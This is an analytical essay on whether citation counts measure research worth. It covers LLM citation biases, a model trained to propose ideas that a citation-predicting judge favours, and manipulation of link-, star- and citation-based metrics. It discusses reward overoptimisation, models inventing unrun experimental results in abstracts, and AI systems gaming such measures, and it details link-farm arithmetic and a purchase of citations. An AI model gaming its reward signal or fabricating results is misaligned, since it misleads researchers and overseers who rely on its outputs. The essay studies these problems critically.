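In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of papers to cite from, so the models weren't limited to papers they remembered. The set contained 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a method of training one model to imitate another. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both obscure and extremely famous work.

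For each of 120 prompts, a model received 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and wrote a short review or opinion piece citing no more than 10 of them. The titles and abstracts were real, but the author names were invented and the years were random. The researchers hid citation counts and publication venues. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took part.

As a baseline, the researchers simulated indifferent choice by drawing the same number of papers at random from each list. They also gave 53 of the prompts to eight experts. The results were:

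| Who chose | Prompts | Share of citations going to the top tenth of papers | Papers never cited, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models | 120 | 23.3–30.2% | 2–20 |
| Indifferent choice | 120 | 15.6% | 0 |
| Eleven models | 53 | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Eight experts | 53 | 18.9% | 2 |
| Indifferent choice | 53 | 18.7% | About 1.6 |

Even if a model picked papers at random, the most-cited tenth would get more than 10% of the citations, because some papers would be picked more often by chance. With 120 prompts, the top twelve papers would get about 16 citations each. For the model whose citations were most concentrated, the top twelve got about 30 each, although a paper appeared in only about 30 lists on average. That model must have cited those twelve papers nearly every time they appeared.

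The limit of 10 was essential because a preference only affects the result when there are more acceptable papers than a model can cite. In trial runs without the limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were indistinguishable from those of a model with no preference.

The models also largely agreed on which papers to favour. The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company.

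The experts showed no comparable shared preference. When the researchers split the prompts into random halves, the experts' preferences in one half barely predicted those in the other (reliability 0.03), while the models' reliabilities were between 0.86 and 0.95. The experts only selected papers, whereas the models also had to write about them, but the models' selections were just as concentrated when they only had to produce a list.

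One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the comparison shows little about how experts differ. Careless choices could also have produced the experts' pattern. The researchers calculate that any consistent preference among the experts was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's.

The models' preferences came mainly from the content of the papers. When the researchers had the titles and abstracts reworded, GPT-5 mini still favoured the same papers. When they moved each title and abstract to a different record, with another invented author and year, it still favoured the same titles and abstracts. Content accounted for about 90% of the variation in how often it cited different papers. The invented names and years accounted for about 5%, mostly because of the names.

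This shows that the models share a preference for certain content, but not whether that preference comes from citation counts. They tended to favour work on core methods and theory over applied work. They may have learned from their training text what kinds of paper get cited, or they may have arrived at similar judgements about what makes a paper worth citing. Developers can also use citation counts as a training reward, but these were general-purpose models.

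In a further experiment, the researchers repeatedly added papers written by the models to the collection and reran the selection with eight of the models. Each model still chose some of the new papers more often than others, but the correlation between the models' preferences was only 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the real papers. The drop may mean that the shared preferences depended partly on knowledge of the real literature. It could also mean that the generated papers differed less in whatever features all the models respond to.

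Using several models removes only part of the concentration, because mixing averages out the biases of individual models but not the ones they share. An equal mixture of all eleven reduced the excess overlap between reference lists by 28% compared with the average single model. The best mixture left about 55% of the excess, and most of its improvement came from dropping the eight most concentrated models. Using the least concentrated model alone did almost as well, leaving about 60%.

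## A model trained to propose research that will be cited

General-purpose language models tend to favour well-cited papers without being trained to. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made citation counts the training signal. They trained one model, the judge, to tell which of two papers has more citations, and then rewarded a second model for proposing research ideas that the judge would pick.

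The paper defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. It defines a publication's impact as the total number of citations it can expect over all future years, so the target is a popularity count. Under this definition, an idea that attracts citations because its topic is fashionable is as good as one that attracts them because it is true and useful. But the stated purpose of the work is to speed up scientific discovery, for which citations are a proxy.

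### Training the judge

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv through 2024. They paired papers from the same subcategory and about the same time, and kept a pair if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. A pair with 100 and 80 citations would be excluded because the lead is only 20% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

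The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out some reasoning and picks a paper. During training it answers eight times for each pair, and each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The largest Qwen3 judge, with 30 billion parameters, improved on every test:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
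|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the same years as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, as measured by the company Altmetric | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

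Tong and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if the judge was right both times, so independent guesses would score 25%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to ignore the order. The smallest model they trained rose from 5% to 62%, and a starting score so far below 25% suggests that it had mostly been choosing by position.

In other ways the tests are easy. In the main test, the more cited paper has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6% on this test.

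The judge can also use hindsight on older papers. When it correctly chose a 2018 paper about Open3D, a software library for 3D data, its reasoning included the library's later wide adoption by researchers. The third row of the table is the best check on this, because those papers appeared after the release of the model that Tong and colleagues used to build the judge. Accuracy on those papers was nearly as high, so memory of famous papers cannot explain most of the result. However, the papers from 2025 had only about seven to nineteen months to collect citations, so they test early attention more than long-term impact.

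### Rewarding the ideas that win

The second model receives the title and abstract of a recent paper and proposes a follow-up, also as a title and abstract. It writes a group of G ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is its win rate:

rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ s(i, j)

The sum covers all the other ideas j, and s(i, j) is 1 if the judge picks idea i over idea j and 0 if it does not. Tong and colleagues used groups of eight, but four ideas are enough to show how it works. They need six comparisons, which might come out like this:

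| Idea | Beats | Reward | Distance from the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | C and D | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | None | 0 | −1.34 |

Training uses the quantity in the last column, so the model becomes more likely to write ideas like A and B and less likely to write ideas like C and D.

The average reward is always 0.5, because the six comparisons among the four ideas produce six wins regardless of the ideas' quality. Even if all four were worthless, the best would still earn 1. The reward therefore cannot show whether the ideas are getting better or worse during training, which requires a separate evaluation.

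A smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters and 77.3% accuracy on the main test, supplied the rewards. It was probably less accurate within a group, since eight ideas from one model about one paper are likely to be closer in quality than two papers whose citation counts differ by at least 32. The 4,000 starting papers were all from 2025 and highly cited, so the ideas were already on popular topics before the judge compared them.

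### What matching by field and year leaves in

Without matching, a judge could do well just by favoring fields that cite more and older papers, which have had more time to collect citations. Matching removes most of both effects, but not the differences within a subcategory, where one topic may have thousands of active researchers and another a few dozen. A paper's citations, like a song's positive ratings, depend on how many people come across it as well as on how good it is.

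The judge's written reasoning suggests that it uses such differences. In one pair from January 2025, a report on Kimi k1.5, a large language model, appeared a day before a paper on formally verified machine learning. The judge correctly chose Kimi, partly because its area was "trending and highly competitive". In another pair, it correctly chose Google's report on Gemini 2.5, partly for its "brand power". Tong and colleagues present the Kimi case as a success because the judge avoided "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". That makes sense for predicting citations, but a funder looking for rigorous work in neglected areas would want a judge that gives such rigor more weight.

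Tong and colleagues tested some simpler explanations. In 541 pairs, both papers came from the same computer science professor, the same subcategory and the same three months. In another 245 pairs, the titles and abstracts were similar in meaning. Training improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 percentage points on these pairs, so the judges learned more than which authors, institutions or broad topics get cited. But two papers on similar topics can differ in fashion or presentation, and Tong and colleagues say that the controls cannot remove every bias.

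A further experiment suggests that much of what the judge learns is specific to each field. Training the 30-billion-parameter model only on computer science raised its accuracy in physics by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 when the training data included physics. The smaller training set probably does not explain the difference, because it raised accuracy in computer science by 9.3 points, almost as much as the 10.1 from the full set. Training on physics could have taught the model what makes good physics, or which physics topics are popular.

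A baseline given only the size and recent growth of each paper's topic would help to separate the two, much as a degree-only baseline does for a network. Tong and colleagues compared the judge only with other language models.

Matching also does not control for differences in presentation. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for a scoring rubric that predicts how many citations a machine-learning paper will have after a year. They then had a model rewrite papers to raise their scores, instructing it to change only the presentation, not the results. With OpenAI's o3, the average rubric score rose by 3.33 points for borderline papers and 2.98 for clearly rejected ones.

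In 79% of 364 pairs, most of the human readers preferred the revised version, so some of this was a real improvement. But the revision did not change the research, so a model can raise a citation-based score without improving the underlying idea. Nobody tested whether the revised papers would attract more citations. Zhao and colleagues warn that citations depend on topic size, timing and promotion on social media, and that people and AI systems are likely to game any such measure.

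### Whether the evaluation could detect worse ideas

Tong and colleagues had the trained and untrained versions of the idea model propose ideas from the same starting papers. Three large language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then voted on which idea was better. The trained version won 81.5% of the time with 30 billion parameters and 76.5% with 4 billion. The results were similar for starting papers published after the training period.

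The evaluators were much stronger than the small judge that had supplied the rewards, and their majority vote was right for 84.4% of real pairs of papers. The idea model would probably not have won so often if it had only learned to exploit peculiarities of the small judge, so its wins are evidence against the crudest kind of reward-model overoptimisation.

But the evaluators, like the judge, were asked which of two papers "has a higher citation count". If training had made the ideas more fashionable and less sound, the trained model's idea might still have been the correct answer. The evaluation can detect a drop in expected citations, but it does not measure scientific quality separately.

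Tong and colleagues also trained the idea model with rewards from a judge that had never been trained on citations. This version still beat the untrained 30-billion-parameter model in 73.0% of comparisons, or 70.5% on later papers. Its margin above the 50% expected from two equal models was between three fifths and three quarters of the full method's margin. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising for what an ordinary language model predicts people will cite, and training the judge on citations added the rest.

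Another problem is that each idea is written as an abstract, and the published examples report results from experiments that nobody has run. One winning abstract claims that tests in mathematics, coding and science confirmed that its method found correct answers the original model could not reach. The summary of Gemini 3 Pro's reasons for choosing this abstract included the word "better-branded". The untrained model also invented results. Bolder claims are an easy way to make an abstract look more citable, but the win rates do not show whether training made the claims bolder.

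Language models' ratings of research ideas can also differ from what happens later. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) collected 200 ideas about AI research, half from a system that looked up papers published before June 2023 and half from the same language model without lookup. An idea scored well if it resembled a later paper that was highly cited or appeared at a leading conference, and scored zero if it resembled none. Ideas averaged 0.297 with lookup and 0.119 without, but another language model rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas produced with lookup, those rated higher for expected impact tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.2).

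Jiang warns that optimising for such ratings could produce ideas that sound impressive but have little substance. The warning applies only partly to Tong and colleagues, whose evaluators compared ideas directly and did well on real papers. Jiang's score is also biased towards popular topics, because it uses the best match among the later papers, and an idea on a crowded topic has more chances of resembling a highly cited paper. The model that wrote the ideas had training data up to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to anticipate.

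In a better test, researchers would compare ideas from several stages of training without knowing which stage each came from, and would judge soundness separately from likely popularity. The published comparison covers only the start and end of training, so it would miss a rise in quality followed by a partial fall. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally, and suggest testing some of them.

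### How well citations track the worth of research

These gaps in the evaluation would matter less if citations tracked quality closely. The largest comparison of the two, *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022), used 87,739 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment, in which experts scored each article for originality, significance and rigour. Citations, adjusted for field and year, correlated positively with the experts' scores in all 34 subject areas, with correlations ranging from 0.1 to 0.5. No field had a citation level above which every article was of the highest quality.

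A correlation ρ can be converted into the chance that the more cited of two random papers is also the better one. If both quantities are normally distributed, the chance is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A judge that predicted citations perfectly would therefore pick the better paper 67% of the time in the field with the highest correlation (0.5) and 53% of the time in the field with the lowest (0.1). It would do better on pairs with a large difference in citations, so Tong and colleagues had a good reason to leave out close pairs.

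These correlations probably understate the relationship. Universities submitted their stronger work, and 84% of the articles received one of the top two grades, so the grades varied little. The experts' scores were also rough, since each assessor had to score about 370 outputs in a year. However, some panels could consult citation data when two assessors disagreed, which would raise the correlations slightly.

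Citation counts averaged over many papers agree with peer review much better than the counts of single papers do. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of UK psychology departments in which average citations had a correlation of 0.9 with peer-review results. Averaging cancels out luck, and training the judge on 720,341 pairs largely does the same, because the judge can only learn patterns that recur in titles and abstracts. A topic's popularity is one of those patterns, so more data will not remove it.

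Citations are less informative about whether a result is correct. *Pandora's Box* summarises a study of three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science, in which papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* reaches the conclusion in its title, based partly on an analysis of 190 replication attempts in psychology. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations do not predict replicability, but calls them a good proxy for scientific interest.

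Other evidence is more favourable to citations as a measure of quality. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) estimated in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* that a published failure to replicate reduced citations of the original paper by 14% on average. The study summarised in *Pandora's Box* found no such correction, and 14% is a small drop for a result that did not hold up. In systems biology, where researchers build computer models of living processes, papers with reproducible models received about 30% more citations between 2013 and 2020, according to *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations*.

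These findings fit together if citations mainly measure use. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* reports that Eugene Garfield, founder of the Science Citation Index, held that citations reflect a source's utility and not its quality. A reproducible computer model is easier to build on, so reliability makes it more useful. A surprising result in psychology can help introduce or support an argument whether or not it is true. A model rewarded for expected citations is therefore likely to learn what other researchers will find useful to cite, which overlaps with good research more in some fields than in others.

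### The case for citations, and two alternatives

Tong and colleagues argue that scientific judgement is scarce and that even experienced researchers have it only in a few areas. Paying experts to compare ideas is expensive and captures individual preferences, while automatic checks can verify mathematics and code but can't judge whether an untested idea is promising. Citations already exist for millions of papers and record how a whole community responded over years. The philosopher David Hume thought a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Tong and colleagues regard citations as such a verdict.

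The paper's strongest evidence is that the judge also predicts peer-review scores, although it never trained on them. Reviewers read the submissions before anyone knew how many citations they would receive. But the test used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's scores, and left out those on which reviewers disagreed most. The two papers in a typical pair were 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale, so the judge could tell very good submissions from very bad ones, which is much easier than choosing among good ones. Its success with Altmetric scores is weaker support, since a judge that had learned only what attracts attention would do well there too.

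Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations depend on journal prestige and author networks, and take years to accumulate, so they are unavailable when someone has to decide whether an idea deserves attention. They trained models on editors' decisions instead. They gave each model a short description of a paper's research question, without its results, authors or journal, and had it predict which of four prestige tiers the journal belonged to.

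The best models scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, the best model scored 59.2%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% on the descriptions where their vote was not tied.

This does not show that the model judges research better than the editors, because it was trained on thousands of examples of which work appears in which tier and was then tested on that knowledge. It may have taken a shortcut by learning which topics the top journals publish. Gong and colleagues reply that surface cues cannot be enough, because untrained models scored close to chance. But training on the tiers could teach a model what those cues mean.

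Journal tiers are partly tied to citations too, because in seven of the eight fields the researchers checked their tiers against citation measures and lists of leading journals. Gong and colleagues also warn that models trained on such records may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn each researcher's taste separately. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals, and the system then predicted their choices on 10 more. Some researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, which no single ranking by citations or prestige could reproduce.

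The system starts with a general model of what researchers value and adjusts it to each person. Its score is the share of choices it predicts correctly, with more weight on those the researcher was confident about. It scored 0.693 with the adjustment and 0.680 without it. The test had only 70 comparisons, so that difference is equivalent to about one choice, and the benefit of personalising is uncertain. When the citation-trained judge of Tong and colleagues replaced the general model, the score after adjustment was 0.644, lower by the equivalent of three or four choices.

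A researcher's own choices are the most direct evidence of their taste, but fifteen comparisons are too few to train a model from scratch. Fan and colleagues therefore used evidence that appears only after publication, such as follow-up work and citations, to help build their general model.

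## Popularity made to order: web links, repository stars and citations

A paper can also have many citations because someone paid for them. In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, other people exploit a proxy for their own ends. When the proxy is a count of connections, they can do this by making more connections. Web search engines faced this problem in the 1990s, and later research shows how to calculate what a fake connection is worth.

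### A link as a vote

Early search engines matched keywords, and advertisers soon learned to manipulate their results. In *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine*, a reprint of their 1998 paper on Google, Brin and Page (2012) proposed also using the links between pages. Their measure, PageRank, treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to. A vote from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page that links to many others splits its vote among them.

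They describe an imaginary surfer who clicks on random links and now and then gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the chance of finding the surfer there. Multiplying it by the number of pages on the web gives a more convenient score, s, which averages 1 if every page links to at least one other:

s(A) = (1 − c) + c × Σ s(T) / L(T)

The sum covers every page T that links to page A, and L(T) is the number of links on T. The constant c, usually 0.85, is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. Every page therefore gets 0.15, even if nobody links to it, plus 85% of the votes it receives.

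### What a link farm gains

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the highest score that a link farm could give its target page. In one of the best arrangements, k supporting pages link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. If each supporting page scores b and the target scores t, then

b = (1 − c) + ct/k

t = (1 − c) + ckb

Putting the first equation into the second gives t = (1 − c)(1 + ck) + c²t, and so

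t = (ck + 1) / (1 + c)

With ten supporting pages, the target scores 9.5/1.85, or about 5.1, and each supporting page scores 0.59. The eleven pages total 11, the same as eleven average pages, so the farm has only redistributed score among its own pages, putting almost half of the total on the page its owner wants people to see.

Each extra page adds about 0.46 to the target's score, regardless of the farm's size. The gain comes from the 0.15 that every page gets without any votes, so the main limit is what the owner can spend on domain names and hosting. If the owners of two ten-page farms cooperate, they can raise both targets' scores from 5.1 to 9.5 without adding any pages, because less of the score flows back to the supporting pages.

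A genuine link can raise a page's score far more than a link from a farm page. If a prominent page has a score of 300 and 20 links, each link carries a vote of 15, which raises the score of a farm's target page by as much as 100 extra supporting pages would. This makes PageRank harder to fake than a plain count of links, but it also gives spammers a strong reason to get links from prominent pages.

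### Trusted seed pages

Search companies employed people to find spam pages and remove them from the index. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, considered this work essential but slow and expensive. They proposed having experts check a small set of "seed" pages and giving a starting trust score only to the seeds the experts approve. Trust then spreads along links by the PageRank formula, which divides each page's trust among its outgoing links and reduces it with every step.

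Brin and Page had already suggested giving the starting score to just one page or a small group, which they thought could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". A farm with no links from outside gets no trust at all, whatever its size:

| What links to the page | Plain count of links | PageRank score | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farm of 10 pages | 10 | 5.1 | 0 |
| A farm of 100 pages | 100 | 46.5 | 0 |
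| Only the prominent page | 1 | 12.9 | Above 0, if trust reaches the prominent page |

The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Spammers can get around this by posting links on unmoderated message boards, or by offering something useful, such as copies of software manuals, on a site that also has hidden links to spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues reported that, in tests on an index of 31 million sites, fewer than 200 good seed sites were enough to filter spam from a significant part of the web.

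Comparing a page's ordinary score with its score from trusted seeds can also expose a farm. The farm's target loses most of its score when its supporting pages lose their starting scores. According to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, about 95% of the sites flagged this way in a 2003 index were the targets of very large farms. That figure does not measure how many farms the method missed.

Other detection methods look for suspicious patterns of links. One searches for too many pages with the same number of links, but it often misses the irregular link farms that more sophisticated spammers build. Another searches for groups of pages that strongly boost one another, but it can also flag bloggers who often link to each other's posts.

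### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source software, counts all votes equally. Users can "star" a software project, known as a repository, and developers often use the number of stars to decide which software to adopt. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched for fakes among 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Their program, StarScout, looks for two patterns:

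- accounts that starred one repository and did almost nothing else
- groups of at least 50 accounts that starred at least ten of the same repositories, with at least half the group starring each one within 30 days

The idea is that a seller must either use throwaway accounts or reuse accounts, and reused accounts tend to act together because the seller has promised delivery by a certain date.

StarScout flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of these repositories had not bought stars, because fake accounts also seem to star popular projects to look normal. The researchers kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up most of the stars in at least one month and more than a tenth of the stars overall. This left 18,617 repositories with 3.8 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts.

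As a check, they ran StarScout on a known malware campaign, where it found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. They also found that 90% of the 18,617 repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that something was wrong with the repositories, but weaker evidence that their stars were fake, since GitHub may have removed many of these repositories for malware or copyright violations. Proving that someone bought a star would usually require private data, such as the accounts' IP addresses.

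Judging by their names, most of the deleted repositories were probably malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Suspected fakes never made up more than about 1% of a month's stars, but in July 2024, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. Fifty stars is a low threshold, so a small number of fakes can greatly change which projects seem popular. GitHub's list of trending projects was less affected. Only 78 repositories with fake-star campaigns appeared in an archive of the list, although the archive covers just five programming languages.

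He and colleagues then examined whether fake stars attract real ones. They followed repositories from month to month and estimated how a 1% increase in each kind of star related to later gains in real stars:

| Stars gained | Next month | Month after | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| 1% more suspected fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

Fake stars had about a fifth of the effect of real ones at first, and after two months the effect became negative. These are correlations, and buying stars may not have caused the later decline, since a short-sighted developer might both buy stars and neglect the project.

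Many buyers do not need real stars, so the long-term penalty is unlikely to deter them. Malware only has to look trustworthy for a few days, and 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days. Other buyers may be start-ups trying to impress investors or programmers trying to impress an employer.

### Fifty citations for $300

Citations affect careers more directly. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues surveyed staff at ten leading universities for *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024). Most respondents who had evaluated other scientists considered citation counts, and over 60% of those who did got the counts mainly from Google Scholar, a free search engine for research. Fewer than 2% of the people contacted replied, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

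Google Scholar also counts citations from papers that no journal has reviewed. To test how much such citations could inflate a profile, Ibrahim and colleagues invented a scientist at an invented university, had ChatGPT write 20 papers that cited only one another, and posted them on preprint servers. The scientist's profile soon showed 380 citations and an h-index of 19, making the scientist the 36th most cited in the field of "Fake News".

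The researchers then bought 50 citations to the fictional scientist for $300 from a company that advertised a citation-boosting service. All 50 appeared within 40 days, in five papers. Four of the papers were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. Two of the five did not mention anything from their reference lists in the main text. The same journal also had clusters of papers that repeatedly cited 11 other authors in bulk, so the company probably had other customers.

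To look for real cases, the researchers collected about 1.6 million profiles and selected five authors with extremely suspicious citation patterns. They matched each one with an author of similar age, field and output. When they counted citations in Scopus instead, a database that selects which journals to include, the suspicious authors lost an average of 96% of the citations from their peak year, and the matched authors lost 43%. Because the researchers chose extreme cases, the comparison illustrates what bulk citation can look like but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

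Ibrahim and colleagues also propose an index for spotting citation manipulation. A scientist's c²-index is the largest number n such that n papers each cite the scientist at least n times. Because famous scientists can legitimately have a high c²-index, an adjusted version multiplies it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers. No Nobel laureate scored above 2 on the adjusted version, while four scientists involved in public scandals scored above 5. They stress that a high score is a warning sign, not proof of misconduct.

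Researchers already knew that fake papers could inflate citation counts on Google Scholar when Ibrahim and colleagues reported the purchase of citations, which they describe as previously undocumented. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) described a similar experiment and warned that anyone could imitate Ike Antkare, a fictitious researcher who became one of the world's most cited scientists. In *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, Richardson (2025) wrote that the service still seemed to have taken no action almost a year after a cat named Larry also acquired an impressive citation record.

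### Cheaper papers to cite from

Language models have made it easier to produce papers that carry fake citations. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* reports on a network of preprints made by rewording genuine research with these models. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found the network while checking who had cited her work. According to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, nobody knows who uploaded the preprints, and the researchers who gained the most citations deny any involvement.

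Language models may also be changing what the sellers offer. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, a 2026 post on the website of ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers, suggests that authors who can generate their own text have less need to buy ghostwritten papers. It describes companies that used to sell papers now selling packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations.

Such packages could affect AI systems that learn from citation counts. When Tong and colleagues trained their judge on pairs of papers, the correct answer was the paper that led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. If two papers had five citations each, the smallest package would be enough to make one of them the correct answer. A few such cases would hardly matter among 720,341 pairs, but bought citations concentrated in one topic could teach a model to favour that topic.

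### What it costs to fake a weighted vote

The fictional scientist's 380 citations match the total for 20 papers that each cite the other 19. PageRank would give each paper in such a group a score of exactly 1, the average, however many citations they exchanged. If PageRank started from trusted seeds instead, each paper would score 0, because nobody outside the group cited them.

A cheat can raise a plain count just by creating more accounts, pages or papers. A trust score weights votes by their source, so to raise it the cheat needs a vote from someone who already has standing, and must deceive or pay that person to get it.

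But the standing of the source is then a proxy too, and people can sell citations from sources that have it. The citation seller told Ibrahim and colleagues that its citations would come from a list of 22 journals, 14 of them indexed by Scopus and some published by Springer and Elsevier. If this is true, counting only citations in Scopus would not stop the trade.

He and colleagues suggest that GitHub could give more weight to stars from active users or from developers who use the software. But about 15% of the accounts in the suspected campaigns already had a more realistic mix of activity, and some seemed to be creating artificial repositories to avoid detection. Giving active users more weight would make faking such activity more valuable.

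Use by other software looks like a better signal. Some of the suspected repositories were linked to a total of 738 published software packages, and about 70% of these packages had no other package depending on them. But this signal may work well partly because few people have had a reason to fake it.

The c²-index has a similar weakness. The 50 citations the researchers bought came from only five papers, so they could not by themselves produce an index above 5. About 1% of scientists with at least 100 citations have an index above 12. Sellers could keep their customers' scores low by spreading citations over more papers, though this would raise their costs.

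Stricter weighting also puts honest people at a disadvantage. The matched authors in the Google Scholar comparison had 43% fewer citations on Scopus, and many of the missing citations were probably genuine. A good new website gets no trust until a trusted site links to it, directly or through others. A new programmer's star would count for less than a veteran's, even if both had found the same software useful.
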